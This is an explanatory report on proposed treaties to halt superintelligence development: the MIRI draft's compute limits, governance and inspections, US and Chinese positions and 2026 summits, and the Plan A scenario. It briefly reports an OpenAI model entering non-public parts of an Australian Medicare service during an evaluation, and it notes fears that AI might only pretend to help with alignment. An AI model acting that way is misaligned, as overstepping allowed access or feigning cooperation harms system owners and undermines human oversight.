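# Great-Power Participation and Sequencing in Proposed Superintelligence Treaties

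## Why does it matter which states join a superintelligence treaty first?

A superintelligence treaty is a proposed agreement under which states would forbid the development of artificial superintelligence (ASI) on their own territory and try to prevent it elsewhere. Superintelligence means AI far more capable than humans at all or nearly all cognitive tasks. (Since September 2026 the White House has also used "super intelligence" to mean AI in general.) No superintelligence treaty exists yet, but several groups have published drafts, and every draft has to address what to do about the United States and China, the two states with the most advanced AI.

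*An International Agreement to Prevent the Premature Creation of Artificial Superintelligence* (Scher, Abecassis and colleagues, 2025) is one of these drafts, written at the Machine Intelligence Research Institute (MIRI), an American nonprofit. Nobody knows at what scale of training a model becomes dangerous, so the draft sets a cautious limit on training compute, the total number of arithmetic operations (FLOP) used to train a model. States would ban training runs above 10²⁴ FLOP, approve and monitor those between 10²² and 10²⁴, and leave smaller ones alone. This limit is low by current standards. DeepSeek-R1, a Chinese model from January 2025, took about four times as much compute to train. People could keep using existing AI. States would also restrict research into better algorithms, since otherwise developers could keep making models more capable without crossing the compute limit.

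Scher and colleagues propose a halt, which might last decades, because they fear losing control of AI. They expect companies to reach superintelligence before anyone has solved the alignment problem of giving such a system the goals its makers intend, and they think a misaligned superintelligence would plausibly lead to human extinction. Experts disagree about how likely that is, but the argument for the treaty doesn't require certainty. In a 2023 survey that Scher and colleagues cite, 38% of respondents from top AI conferences saw at least a 10% chance of an extremely bad outcome, such as extinction, if AI comes to outperform humans at every task. Governments tolerate nothing close to a 10% risk from nuclear power.

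### How a treaty comes to bind a state

For most important treaties, a state that signs promises only to seriously consider ratification, the formal act by which it agrees to be bound. Under the Vienna Convention on the Law of Treaties, the 1969 agreement that codifies the rules, a signatory must not defeat the treaty's purpose while it decides whether to ratify, but it takes on the full obligations only once it does. To ratify, an American president needs the consent of two-thirds of the senators present. In China, the Standing Committee of the National People's Congress decides. Ratification can come years after signature, or never. The United States signed the Vienna Convention itself in 1970 and has not ratified it, although it treats much of the text as customary law.

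A treaty enters into force, binding the states that have ratified it, once their ratifications meet the condition set in its text. The simplest condition is a minimum number of ratifying states. Other states can then accede, which means they take on the same obligations in a single step.

Under the Vienna Convention, a treaty creates no duties for a state that never joins, unless that state consents to them. Members can offer a nonmember money, refuse to trade with it or threaten it, but they cannot accuse it of breaking a treaty it never accepted.

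Members can usually leave a treaty. *International Agreements to Limit Frontier AI* (Finke, 2026) reviews a set of arms-control and environmental treaties, from the Washington Naval Treaty to the Paris Agreement, and finds none with specific criteria for ending the treaty as a whole. They mostly regulate the departure of a single dissatisfied state. The Treaty on the Non-Proliferation of Nuclear Weapons, for example, lets a member withdraw if it discloses the extraordinary events that led it to do so. A withdrawal can still be disputed under such a clause, and the United Nations does not recognize North Korea's as legitimate. If a treaty has no exit clause, the Vienna Convention presumes that members may not leave unless they meant to allow it or the nature of the treaty implies it.

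Which states join could also affect whether members can leave. The Vienna Convention lets a state invoke a fundamental change of circumstances to withdraw from a treaty, under narrow conditions. Finke thinks a likely case would be a nonmember gaining a realistic chance of building more advanced AI than the members have. This seems doubtful as law, because the parties must not have foreseen the change, and the negotiators of a superintelligence treaty would have discussed this possibility at length. A government that wants this exit would therefore be wiser to have it written into the treaty.

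Finke also bases the recommended notice period for withdrawal on how quickly a nonmember could build a frontier data center. A nonmember that was well behind might acquire enough chips for a training run at the treaty's limit and start building a data center for them. The fastest construction of a frontier facility so far took around four months, so Finke recommends four months' notice to let members leave before the nonmember drew ahead. This is relatively short, at the 28th percentile among 86 international agreements in an earlier study. States outside the treaty therefore affect its terms for members, and may affect how long members stay.

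### Why one builder is enough

Scher and colleagues think a single builder anywhere would defeat the purpose of a superintelligence treaty. Economists call this a weakest-link problem, like a sea wall whose lowest stretch decides whether the town floods, however high the rest is. A climate treaty, by contrast, can do some good even if some countries stay out, because each ton of carbon dioxide a country does not emit is a ton less in the atmosphere, whatever other countries do.

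An example with five made-up states, A to E, shows how much a superintelligence treaty differs from a climate treaty. Each state emits 20 units of carbon a year and halves its emissions if it joins a climate treaty. Without a superintelligence treaty, the states would build superintelligence after 60, 66, 84, 96 and 120 months respectively. A state that joins one stops working on superintelligence.

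| States that join | Yearly emissions under the climate treaty | First superintelligence under the other treaty |
|---|---|---|
| None | 100 | Month 60 |
| C, D and E | 70 | Month 60 |
| B, C, D and E | 60 | Month 60 |
| A | 90 | Month 66 |
| A and B | 80 | Month 84 |
| All five | 50 | Never, while the treaty holds |

If five states have equal emissions, any four of them can deliver four-fifths of the possible cut. A superintelligence treaty joined by four of the five can achieve nothing if A is the state that stays out. The order of joining matters for the same reason. Membership by C, D and E is worth nothing while A and B stay out, but becomes essential once they join.

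The gaps in the example are based on estimates by Scher and colleagues. They think that if the United States paused alone, the nearest Chinese company would catch up in around six months. If the United States and China both stopped but nobody enforced the halt elsewhere, the next closest developer would probably take a couple of years to catch up. They therefore conclude that a halt "must extend to all countries."

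The table measures a delay only by its length, but two extra years might be worth a great deal if researchers used them to make progress on alignment. It also assumes that the five states build independently. In practice, a state close behind the leader learns from what the leader publishes and sells, so the follower may also slow down when the leader stops. A state that could never build superintelligence itself might also make something the builders need. If C produced the chips for A's data centers, C's membership could delay A's development of superintelligence. The case for starting a treaty without the leading powers depends heavily on that possibility.

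The weakest-link argument applies to the danger of a system that nobody can control, but not to every danger from AI. For example, Scher and colleagues hope that a halt would also prevent mass unemployment, but a country acting alone could protect at least some of its workers by keeping the most disruptive systems out of its own offices, whatever its neighbors did. Someone who thinks alignment is likely to go well also has much less reason to accept the argument.

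### Who could build it

If one builder is enough, we need to know who the builders might be. Frontier AI, meaning the most capable general-purpose models at a given time, needs enormous numbers of specialized chips, which are spread very unevenly across countries. *Geopolitics of AI*, by the research group Epoch AI, gives the latest national shares, dated October 27, 2026. It estimates from customs records that 72% of the AI computing power added worldwide since 2022 has ended up in the United States and about 10% in China, including the chips that China makes itself. All other countries share the remaining 18% or so.

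These shares describe where chips are, not who owns them. At the end of 2025, Chinese companies together owned just over 5% of the world's AI computing power, less than any one of the top American cloud companies, according to Epoch AI's *Introducing the AI Chip Owners explorer*. That figure excludes computing power that Chinese companies rent abroad. Smuggling makes China's computing power even harder to measure. In April 2026, Epoch AI estimated that smugglers had brought between 290,000 and 1.6 million H100-equivalents into the country through 2025 (the H100 is an Nvidia chip that analysts use as a unit). The median estimate, 660,000, would be roughly a third of all the computing power China had. Uncertainty this large is a problem for a treaty that works by counting chips.

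No third country comes near the leaders in AI computing power. The Carnegie Endowment noted in June 2026 that all of Europe's publicly reported major AI data centers together appear to have less computing power than one cluster that Amazon runs for the AI company Anthropic in New Carlisle, Indiana. In the debate over these treaties, middle powers are states that do not lead in frontier AI but have economic or supply-chain importance. The clearest case is Taiwan, although most governments do not formally recognize it as a state. One Taiwanese company, TSMC, makes almost every leading AI chip, according to Stanford HAI's *AI Index Report 2026*. Taiwan therefore corresponds to C, which has the chips in the example above.

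China trails the United States by much less in model capabilities than in computing power. In early 2026, Epoch AI found that every model at the frontier of its capabilities index since 2023 had been American, and that Chinese models had trailed by an average of seven months. The gap ranged from four to 14 months. CAISI, the US government's Center for AI Standards and Innovation, tested the Chinese model DeepSeek V4 Pro in April 2026 and estimated that it was about eight months behind.

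The most recent estimate is much smaller. Raschka (2026), in *How Far Behind Are Open-Weight Models?*, looked at models whose weights, the numbers that make up a trained model, anyone can download. For each one, he found the first day on which a publicly available proprietary model had reached the same score on a common index. On December 3, 2026, the best open-weight model was China's Kimi K3.1 Pro, whose score Anthropic's Claude Fable 5.1 had reached 93 days earlier. The gap was 64 days when Kimi's weights came out on November 4. It grows by a day every day between releases, so a single reading can mislead. Gaps at launch are easier to compare. DeepSeek-R1 was 130 days behind, Kimi K3 was 95 and Kimi K3.1 Pro was 64. Three launches are too few to establish a trend, but they give no sign that China is falling further behind.

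The estimates differ so much partly because they test different things. In *Open-weight AI models are 6-7 months behind on cyber*, for instance, Barry estimated that the best open-weight model, the Chinese GLM-5.3, trailed in cybersecurity by more than twice Raschka's overall gap. All these comparisons also depend on models that the public or the testers can access, and Raschka points out that labs may have reached the same scores earlier in private. The 2026 figures suggest that China trails by three to eight months.

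The American lead of about four months is an estimate of how long a Chinese company might need to reach a point that an American company has already reached. It is a poor guide to how fast the Chinese company would advance from there, with nobody ahead to learn from and about a seventh of the computing power in its country. Scher and colleagues also say that nobody knows how far today's best models are from superintelligence. But the lead itself may matter most to the US government, and it is about as long as Finke's notice period. If the United States stopped and then had to wait four months before it could lawfully start again, it might have no lead left by then.

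Proposals for reaching universal membership follow three main sequences. In the MIRI draft, the United States and China conclude the treaty first, and their combined influence brings in nearly everyone else. In the example, A and B would join first and then have about two years to deal with C. A coalition-first design, such as a draft written for middle powers, starts with willing states like C, D and E, which gain no time unless they can bring in A and B or slow them down. In a restraint-first sequence, one leading power limits its own development without a treaty and goes further if its rival responds in kind. A would therefore act alone and risk losing its lead of a few months if B did not reciprocate.

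## What have the United States and China said and agreed about binding limits on AI?

By December 2026, neither the United States nor China had accepted a binding limit on the development of frontier AI. They had agreed with each other to talk about AI, to share warnings of serious incidents and, according to the United States, to keep humans involved in military decisions, none of which prohibits building superintelligence.

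Nearly all the international statements the United States and China have made about AI are political and create no legal duties, so either government can abandon them without breaking the law. Domestic laws bind companies, but the government that made them can repeal them without another country's consent.

The statements also differ in what they would restrict. A rule that only a person may order a nuclear strike restricts how a government uses AI, and a rule that companies must test a model before selling it restricts release. Only a limit on development, such as a cap on training compute, would do what the proposed superintelligence treaties would require.

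### The American position

The American government was once a little closer to such a limit than it is now. On October 30, 2023, President Biden signed an executive order that required companies to report any training run above 10²⁶ FLOP to the government. This threshold was a hundred times the scale at which the MIRI draft would ban training, and companies that reported a run could go ahead with it. Two days later, at a summit at Bletchley Park in England, the United States, China, 26 other countries and the European Union issued the Bletchley Declaration. They warned that the most capable AI models could cause "serious, even catastrophic, harm," deliberately or not, and promised to study the risks together. The declaration is a political statement and does not restrict AI development or use.

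President Trump revoked Biden's order on January 20, 2025, the first day of his second term. Three weeks later, at a summit in Paris, Vice President JD Vance warned that excessive regulation could kill the AI industry, and the United States refused to sign the closing statement. About 60 countries signed it, including China. The statement was a nonbinding text about inclusive and sustainable AI, and it set no limit on development.

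The White House's AI Action Plan of July 2025 described a race for global dominance in AI, which the administration meant to win by removing regulations and building data centers faster. The administration accused international bodies of promoting burdensome rules and wanted American diplomats to counter Chinese influence in those bodies. The plan also has CAISI, the government's testing center, evaluate frontier models for national security risks, such as help with making weapons. But the tests only give the government information, and the plan includes no power to stop a company from training a model that does badly on them.

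In September 2025 President Trump told the UN General Assembly that his government would lead an effort to enforce the Biological Weapons Convention with an AI verification system. But the next day Michael Kratsios, the director of the White House Office of Science and Technology Policy, told the Security Council that the United States rejected "centralized control and global governance of AI."

A US executive order of June 2026 called for a voluntary framework that would give officials access to the best models up to 30 days before release, and it disclaimed any licensing requirement. In the same month, however, the Commerce Department used export controls to make Anthropic withdraw its two most advanced models for almost three weeks. *The Many Open Questions About the Trump Administration's New De Facto AI Model Licensing System* (Lawfare, October 2026) therefore describes the result as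 licensing in practice. This is the closest the United States has come so far to a binding restriction on frontier AI. It applies to release, so a company could keep training a larger model in the meantime. Still, the episode suggests that Washington could enforce a limit on American companies if it wanted one.

Trump has made clear that he opposes global controls on AI. In September 2026, he told the UN General Assembly that the United States would encourage the technology and reject any global mechanism to control it, as Stan reported in *‘Always under human control’* (2026). That month he also began to call AI "super intelligence," or "SI," because he disliked the older term. On November 19, at the Asia-Pacific Economic Cooperation summit in Shenzhen, he again opposed global regulation that could control or stifle AI, according to EconoTimes' *Trump Rejects Global AI Rules as Xi Urges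 U.S.-China Safety Coordination* (2026). But he conceded that the technology had harmful elements that needed careful management.

The White House's use of "super intelligence" to mean AI in general can mislead people who follow the treaty debate. Under that usage, a ban on "super intelligence" would cover every chatbot, and two presidents can discuss "super intelligence" without mentioning systems more capable than humans.

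American officials object most consistently to global institutions. When the United States and China set up a dialogue on AI in September 2026, Kratsios wrote that his country was committed to AI diplomacy, but that this "cannot be allowed to drift toward global governance." Stan, who quotes the remark in *US and China agree a super intelligence dialogue and incident channel* (2026), adds that Washington has also asked the G20 not to govern AI. Because an agreement between two governments is not obviously global governance, a treaty that starts with China would fit the administration's stated principles slightly better than one that starts at the UN. Trump's dislike of guardrails would count against either.

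### The Chinese position

Chinese officials have asked for international rules on AI since 2023. That July, Zhang Jun, then China's ambassador to the UN, told the Security Council that humanity must be able to press the "pause button" at critical moments. This may be the nearest any Chinese official has come to endorsing a halt. But Zhang called only for the ability to pause, and did not say who should decide to use it or what would count as a critical moment.

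Three months later Xi Jinping announced the Global AI Governance Initiative, a non-binding list of principles that is still the basis of China's position. China called for AI to remain under human control at all times, for tests matched to the level of risk, and for discussions at the UN about an international institution. It also insisted that all countries have equal rights to develop and use AI and opposed attempts to hold others back through technological monopolies or exclusive groups.

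China has had binding domestic rules, called the Interim Measures, for companies that offer generative AI to the Chinese public since August 2023. If a service could influence public opinion, the company must also carry out a security assessment and register its algorithm. But the measures exempt organizations that develop AI without offering it to the public in China. A Chinese lab therefore has to satisfy the regulator before it releases a chatbot, but not before it trains a much more capable model for its own use.

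In Shanghai in July 2025, three days after the White House published its plan, Premier Li Qiang presented a Chinese action plan for global AI governance. It is also nonbinding, and combines safety assessment and common standards with computing infrastructure, open-source software and help for poorer countries. Li also proposed a World AI Cooperation Organization, which began work in July 2026 with 29 member countries, none of them a major Western democracy, as Roytburg reported in *The U.S. and China are quietly talking AI guardrails* (2026). Beijing has presented the organization to developing countries as a way to share AI that a few American companies would otherwise dominate. Members who join for that purpose are unlikely to want a limit on development. In September, Pakistan, one of the founders, warned the Security Council against using safety as a reason to deny countries technology.

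In Shanghai in July 2026, Xi called for shared governance rules and technical standards. At the White House in September, he said that China and the United States had a responsibility to ensure that the development of AI is "always under human control." In Shenzhen in November, he urged the two countries to coordinate against AI security risks. None of these speeches or plans contains a cap on training compute or model capabilities, and no official Chinese document appears to have endorsed one.

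Xi's principle that AI should always be under human control could still be useful to a negotiator. If nobody could control a superintelligence, as Scher and colleagues fear, a government that holds this principle should not allow anyone to build one. But Chinese officials have repeated the phrase for three years without giving a numerical threshold, a test or a procedure for deciding when a system is uncontrollable. A company that expects to control its next model can therefore accept the principle and continue building the model.

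Beijing is also suspicious of those who call for a slowdown. After several heads of American AI companies called for one in September 2026, Chinese leaders and state-backed media dismissed the warnings of Anthropic's Dario Amodei as fearmongering that would help the United States. Trump called such fears a "sick conspiracy" that would help China. *U.S. And China Vow Greater Cooperation On AI* (2026), a news report that describes both reactions, reported that the rhetoric had since softened, especially in Beijing.

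Either accusation could be right, depending on the version of the proposal, but they can't both be right about the same version. A freeze on the number of chips in each country would preserve the large American lead in computing power. A single ceiling for all training runs would restrict the United States more than China, because American companies would reach it first. China has never had to say which limit it would refuse, because nobody with the power to offer either has done so.

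Hours before he met Xi in September, Trump posted that he wanted to leave AI "exactly where it is" and that China's position was the same. The Business Times' *‘Under human control’* (2026) instead found some openness to boundaries in what Xi said that day. Trump seems to be right that Beijing is not asking for a cap on development, but he is wrong if he means that it shares his opposition to international rules, which Beijing has been requesting since 2023.

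### Geneva and Lima

The two governments first agreed to hold talks on the risks of advanced AI in November 2023, when Biden and Xi met in California two weeks after the Bletchley summit. Officials met in Geneva on May 14, 2024. The Americans raised the misuse of AI, including by China, and the Chinese complained about American restrictions on their technology sector. The two sides issued no joint statement and did not meet again for these talks before Biden left office.

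The United States and China cooperated more easily at the UN, where each cosponsored the other's resolution on AI in 2024. The American resolution was on safe and trustworthy AI, and the Chinese one was on helping other countries build up their AI capacity. The General Assembly adopted both by consensus, but its resolutions on such matters do not bind its members, and neither resolution proposed a limit on AI development.

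Biden and Xi reached their one specific understanding on AI in Lima on November 16, 2024, when they affirmed that humans should keep control over the decision to use nuclear weapons. Both governments published the sentence in almost the same words. It is a political commitment about use, with no means of verification. It also does not address the AI systems that would advise the humans, so a model that wrongly reported incoming missiles could still lead a president to order a strike. The commitment nevertheless shows that the two governments can agree on the text of a rule about AI when it does not require either to give up anything it wants.

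### The three summits of 2026

Trump and Xi met in Beijing in May 2026 and agreed to start a new round of talks on AI safety, according to *Renewed US-China AI dialogue serves US security interests* (Chow, 2026). They discussed guardrails, but *The last Trump-Xi AI talks produced nothing. Round two* (Stan, 2026) notes that they signed nothing.

On September 20, shortly before Xi's state visit to Washington, US Treasury Secretary Scott Bessent met Chinese officials in New York and proposed a system of alerts for AI incidents that threaten national security. Stanciuc reported in *The US has proposed an AI incident alert system to China* (2026) that the proposal left out chip export controls. China's commerce ministry described the meeting as the two countries' first dialogue on AI, although they had already discussed AI in Geneva. The Chinese participants came from the team that handles trade,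 and China Daily's *Chinese, US teams hold dialogues on AI related issues* (2026) treats the AI exchange as part of the economic consultations.

Trump and Xi then talked for about 90 minutes at the White House on September 24. Afterward, each government published its own account of what they had agreed instead of a joint text.

| | White House | Chinese government |
|---|---|---|
| Name of the talks | U.S.-China Super Intelligence (SI) Dialogue | China-U.S. AI Dialogue |
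| Purpose | To exchange views on the risks and benefits of SI | To exchange views on the risks and benefits of AI |
| Next exchange | By November 2026 | In November 2026 |
| Incidents | A bilateral communication channel for SI incidents | A bilateral communication channel for AI incidents |

The American and Chinese versions are nearly identical apart from the vocabulary. The White House said that both leaders had agreed to replace "artificial intelligence" with "super intelligence," but the Chinese government kept the old term, as did Xinhua, the state news agency, in *Urgent* (2026). By November, China's foreign ministry was using the American term when it reported Trump's side of a conversation. The difference could matter in a formal agreement, where the two sides would have to define what they were restricting. Neither of the September versions limits development or even use.

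The incident channel is the most concrete part of the agreement, but the governments have published very little about it. The White House did not explain what counts as an incident. Berkowitz (2026), in *U.S. and China agree to "super intelligence" dialogue amid AI tensions*, could not establish what each side would have to tell the other. Two months later the public still did not know who would staff the channel or what should happen after an alert, according to EconoTimes' *U.S.-China AI Talks Are Due in November, but Alert Thresholds Remain Unclear* (2026).

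Christopher LaRoche argued in the Bulletin of the Atomic Scientists that the United States and China still lack shared criteria for when to notify each other of AI incidents and a common understanding of how to respond. In a case from June 2026, OpenAI said that one of its models had entered non-public parts of an Australian Medicare statistics service during an internal training and evaluation exercise. OpenAI found no evidence that the model had reached individual patients' records. LaRoche warned that if a similar model got into a Chinese government system, the United States might regard it as a minor accident that needed no alert, while China, having heard nothing, might take it for an attack.

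The Australian case also shows why the channel could matter more to a treaty than its modest wording suggests. Models can cause incidents before release, so a serious reporting duty would have to cover what happens inside AI companies. Such reports would give each government some information about the other country's most dangerous accidents, but the duty to report would not stop a company from resuming training the next day.

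In a speech on November 10, Bessent described a wider agenda. He expected the two sides to compare how they test advanced models before release and how they keep human judgment in command, according to Reuters' *US-China AI cooperation and competition* (2026). China's public summary of the dialogue had not mentioned either subject. Even a shared testing standard would restrict only the release of models, unless the governments also agreed to stop training models that failed. Bessent also warned against illusions about the differences between the two countries.

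The next exchange was due that month, but as of November 17 the governments had not announced a separate date for it. Bessent had said the leaders' meeting in Shenzhen would advance the dialogue. Press accounts of that meeting describe what Trump and Xi said about AI but do not mention a separate session of experts, so it is unclear whether the promised exchange took place or whether the leaders' conversation counted as the exchange.

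After that conversation, Trump told NBC on November 19 that he and Xi shared a strong interest in the subject and thought it would be good to have at least "minimum guardrails," but that they had not discussed what these would be. BigGo Finance's *US, China Leaders Agree on "Minimum Guardrails" for AI at Third Summit* (2026) presents this as an agreement, but it relies on Trump's description in an interview, and the Chinese foreign ministry's account of the meeting does not describe any specific safety mechanism. The phrase commits neither side to anything until someone defines it. The leaders spoke for about an hour and also discussed trade, farm products, Iran and oil shipments. Three days earlier, Washington had tightened its restrictions on China's access to advanced chips.

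The next day, Bessent told CNBC that Trump and Xi had also agreed that humans should always be involved in military decisions, and that AI should not be autonomous in "major military actions." The exact scope is unclear, because AsiaOne's *Trump, Xi agreed that military AI decisions should involve humans, Bessent says* (2026) also quotes him as saying that no major military operation should begin without a human being involved. An AI system that chose its own targets after a human had approved the operation would satisfy the second version but not the first.

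This understanding is broader than the Lima statement because it extends beyond nuclear weapons. But it is also weaker, because the leaders in Lima spoke of human control, and a human can be involved in a decision without controlling it. Both governments published the Lima statement, whereas the public knows of the 2026 understanding mainly through Bessent. He does not claim that it would slow AI down. He said competition between the two countries would not affect it, and in the same interview he called for American labs to keep their lead.

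### A first step or a substitute?

Some observers see the dialogue as a first step that could eventually lead to limits. A research center at Fudan University in Shanghai argued that the May summit mattered, even without an immediate breakthrough, because it helped the two sides develop a shared understanding of "bottom lines" and keep talking. The Express Tribune's *China says dialogue with US ‘important pathway’ for advancing AI* (2026) reports that China called the dialogue an important pathway for advancing AI in September. ABC News' *China and the US agree to set up a new AI safety channel* (2026) quotes Wang Zichen of the Center for China and Globalization, a Beijing think tank, who saw the meetings between officials and the military contacts planned in September as an effort to make the relationship less dependent on the two leaders. The article also reports that the summit brought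 no major breakthrough.

This reading is worth taking seriously because a treaty would need the same definitions as these smaller steps. To make an incident channel work, the governments will have to agree on what a serious incident is. To compare tests, they will have to agree on which abilities are dangerous and how to measure them. Kyle Chan of the Brookings Institution thinks cooperation might begin with limited exchanges of non-sensitive technical information, though he warns that distrust could hinder it. The subject matter has also grown since May, from a plan for talks to an incident channel and then an understanding about military decisions.

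But nothing the two sides have added so far restricts development, and the American officials involved do not describe limits as the goal. *US Treasury Secretary Scott Bessent on AI race with China* (2026) notes that the dialogue includes no commitment to slow AI development. Kratsios wants to keep the dialogue from growing into something larger. Trump's September post named the Department of Justice as America's guardrail, which suggests that he thinks existing law is enough. Bessent, who has done most of the negotiating, said that month that "nothing else would matter" if China won the AI race, as Gonzalez reported in *US ramps up China rhetoric ahead of upcoming meeting* (2026). Someone who believes this has little reason to want the race to stop, but could still strongly want a hotline because it makes the race less likely to end in an accidental war.

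The dialogue could even make limits less likely, because both leaders can point to it as a response to public fear of AI without giving anything up. The two countries were not negotiating limits before the dialogue began, so it has not displaced any negotiation. But it is hard to know whether it has relieved pressure that would otherwise have led to one.

On the evidence so far, the dialogue is a way to manage the AI race. It could still become a first step toward binding limits, since a future American administration would inherit the channel and any definitions officials had worked out. A better sign would be a threshold for reportable incidents in both governments' texts, or any mention of training AI models. Trump and Xi plan to meet for a fourth time in mid-December, at the G20 summit in Miami, where Reuters expects them to settle unfinished business on tariffs.

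## How would a treaty that starts with the United States and China work?

The MIRI draft would put the United States and China jointly in charge of AI development in every member state. The two governments would set the limits, pay for the treaty's staff and watch each other with their own intelligence services. Other members would accept the same limits without a vote on them.

Scher and colleagues define superintelligence as AI that could plan and carry out the destruction of humanity. Because nobody can safely test for that ability, any unauthorized development above the treaty's limits counts as an attempt to build superintelligence, even without proof that the developer meant to build it. Whoever sets those limits therefore decides what the ban covers.

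### The Executive Council

The treaty's governing body, the Executive Council, would start with two members, the United States and China. It would decide policy, adopt the budget and appoint the Director-General of a Coalition Technical Body, whose staff would track chips, review training runs and propose changes to the limits. The Council could make new decisions only by consensus, so if the two countries disagreed, the existing rules would stay in place. Either country could also veto a decision of the technical body.

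This could be too slow for AI, so the Director-General may act alone when waiting would be dangerous. For example, if researchers found a way to train models with much less compute, the Director-General could lower the limit on training compute the same day. The change would last thirty days, and either power could then end it by withholding approval.

Under the MIRI draft, other members could recommend amendments, but the Council would not have to adopt them. An amendment would take effect once the United States and China agreed on it. All members would attend a review conference every three years, which could discuss the treaty but not change it. Under the Vienna Convention, by contrast, an amendment binds only the states that accept it, unless the treaty provides otherwise. An amendment to the UN Charter, for example, binds every member once two-thirds of the members have ratified it,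 including all five permanent members of the Security Council.

Scher and colleagues say the Council is modeled on the Board of Governors that oversees nuclear inspections, but the resemblance is loose because that board has 35 members and can outvote any of them. The Council could grow, and the draft leaves open which countries would join because strong states will bargain over seats before they sign. In MIRI's *Summary* of the draft, however, the Council consists "initially and perhaps ultimately" of the United States and China.

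Taiwan's chipmaking makes it essential to the treaty, but China would not let it sign as a state. Scher and colleagues propose copying an arrangement from nuclear policy. Taiwan is not a party to the Non-Proliferation Treaty, but it says it is bound by that treaty's principles, and it admits international inspectors under a three-way agreement with the United States and the International Atomic Energy Agency. A similar agreement could open Taiwan's chip factories to inspection without settling whether it is a state.

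### Who checks whom

The United States and China would also control individual projects in other countries. Before a training run between 10²² and 10²⁴ FLOP, a developer would have to give the technical body all its code and data. American and Chinese inspectors would then visit the facility to check that the developer used only techniques from an approved list. Both would have to give written permission before training could begin.

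The lower limit would affect universities as well as large companies. A cluster of 16 H100 chips, about what a well-funded university lab owns, reaches 10²² FLOP in around a week. A Brazilian university could need written permission from two foreign governments for a computation of that size. The technical body could make exceptions for safe uses, such as medicine and self-driving cars, but either power could veto those exceptions too.

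Members would have 120 days to put every cluster larger than 16 H100-equivalents into declared facilities, where inspectors could reach it. Owners could keep their chips and use them for permitted work.

Neither power would have to trust the technical body's findings. According to MIRI, the treaty would commit both to verifying compliance through their own intelligence capabilities, and members could not interfere with this verification. A member could also request a challenge inspection, a visit to a suspicious site at short notice. But the Council would have to approve the inspection, and because it would have two members and decide by consensus, each power could apparently block inspections of its own sites. The draft takes challenge inspections from the Chemical Weapons Convention, under which an inspection goes ahead unless three-quarters of that treaty's council vote to stop it.

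The Council would also arbitrate disputes, which poses the same difficulty when one of its two members is the accused. An American president who suspected a hidden Chinese data center would have to rely on satellites and spies to find evidence, and on American power to respond. The draft allows members to respond with measures ranging from sanctions to, as a last resort, force. Between the leading powers, the treaty would mostly leave each side to do its own monitoring and enforcement. That may be all two rivals would accept, but it makes the treaty's effectiveness depend on how good their intelligence about each other is.

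### The path to a full agreement

Scher and colleagues do not expect the two governments to adopt all this at once. They describe six stages, without dates, as a "hypothetical scenario rather than a recommendation." The first four lead up to the treaty.

| Stage | What the United States and China would do | Position in December 2026 |
|---|---|---|
| 1. Declaration and tracking | Jointly renounce some uses of AI, including first use of AI-driven cyberattacks on critical infrastructure. Start tracking chips and declare some of the results. | Statements about human control of nuclear weapons and human involvement in military decisions. No known cyber pledge or exchange of chip data. |
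| 2. Disclosure and notice | Open secure channels between officials. Report confidentially each year on the most consequential AI systems and data centers. Give advance notice of major training runs. | Agreement on an incident channel. No known reports or advance notice. |
| 3. Limits and tests | Negotiate limits on training, chips and research, and test ways to verify them. | Not begun |
| 4. Full agreement | Put the treaty into practice. | Not begun |

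In the fifth stage, the world would use the halt to solve alignment and prepare for the social effects of superintelligence, and in the sixth it would build superintelligence safely. Other countries would get involved gradually, making voluntary disclosures in the second stage and commitments in the third. Once the treaty existed, its members would try to persuade the holdouts to join.

The two governments have so far adopted the least demanding measures from the first two stages. An incident channel lets them report problems that have already happened. Advance notice of training runs would be the first step to affect development itself, because each side would have to tell its rival before building a stronger model. The United States had the domestic half of such a system, Biden's reporting rule, until Trump revoked it.

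The two governments needed three years of on-and-off talks to get this far. MIRI answers that political will often seems absent until it suddenly appears, perhaps after a near miss or a surge of public support. But a crisis would not speed up the technical work. Scher and colleagues cite an estimate of two to five years to develop secure monitoring devices for chips, so their treaty would begin with on-site inspectors. To have the option of a treaty, governments would have to start work on verification well before they wanted one.

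### Plan A

The main alternative design is Plan A, which the AI Futures Project, an American nonprofit, released on July 9, 2026. Its six authors include Thomas Larsen and Daniel Kokotajlo, according to Axios' *First look* (2026). They present it as a story in which the American government makes only good decisions while other governments pursue their own interests. The AI Futures Project's *AI 2040* announcement calls it a recommendation, not a prediction. In the story, the deal delays the arrival of superintelligence from 2030 to 2040.

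In *Executive summary*, the blogger hardlyworking1 describes a scenario in which the United States and China reach agreement in 2029. They first pause research on AI capabilities while they declare their computing power and negotiate. Then they let companies resume under a shared ceiling on capabilities, which both countries raise at the same time. In the mid-2030s, they stop at AI that matches the best human experts and use millions of these systems, confined to guarded data centers, to work on alignment. If alignment is still unsolved in 2040, the pause can continue.

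The MIRI draft, by Scher and colleagues, would stop much earlier than Plan A, before AI can automate AI research. Plan A lets AI pass that point and relies on it to do most of the alignment work. Scher and colleagues call a short pause based on automated alignment research an irresponsible gamble, since early systems may be unable to solve the problem or may only pretend to help. In an interview published by Rodriguez and Cox (2026), Kokotajlo put the chance of total catastrophe at roughly 15% even if governments followed Plan A. He called it "playing Russian roulette with everyone," but he thinks the alternatives are worse.

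The authors do not want to wait much longer than a decade, partly because they expect some cheating. The blogger Scott Alexander, who wrote some of the scenario's text, explains why in Astral Codex Ten's *Introducing Plan A* (2026). The two countries would jointly control the supply of new chips, find the existing ones and move them all to data centers that each side could audit. The project estimates that the countries could find 98.5% of existing chips, and that a secret program running on the rest would need more than a decade to become decisive.

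That estimate seems optimistic for China. Alexander expects investigators to trace the chips outside giant data centers through the sales records of companies like Nvidia. But smugglers may have supplied about a third of China's computing power, and a manufacturer's records would not show where those chips ended up. Investigators could still find many of them, because large data centers are hard to hide, but they would have trouble finding the ones in small clusters.

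Another danger of Plan A is that companies would keep building data centers. If the deal collapsed, the world might by then have ten or a hundred times as much computing power, and the race would restart much faster than before. Forethought's *Plan A’s problem with dry tinder* points out that this matters less to someone who already expects disaster. If extinction is 99% likely without a deal, a faster race can hardly raise the risk, but if the risk is 10% because a shortage of computing power would slow AI down, the extra chips could raise it a great deal.

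The proposed solution is mutually assured compute destruction. The United States might build its new data centers in Mongolia and China might build its own in Canada, within easy reach of the other power. Each country's chips would also stop working unless the other country kept sending them a coded signal. If either side broke the deal, both would lose the computing power they had built since the deal began.

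### Why start with two?

Under a consensus rule, decisions would be easiest with only the United States and China as members, because every additional government would also have to agree. If each member of a council had a 90% chance of accepting a proposed change, independently of the others, two members would both accept it 81% of the time, but ten would all accept it only 35% of the time. Scher and colleagues similarly think a small Council would let the treaty respond quickly as AI changes.

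These two governments also have jurisdiction over most of the world's AI computing power, so a treaty between them might delay superintelligence by a couple of years even before any third country joined.

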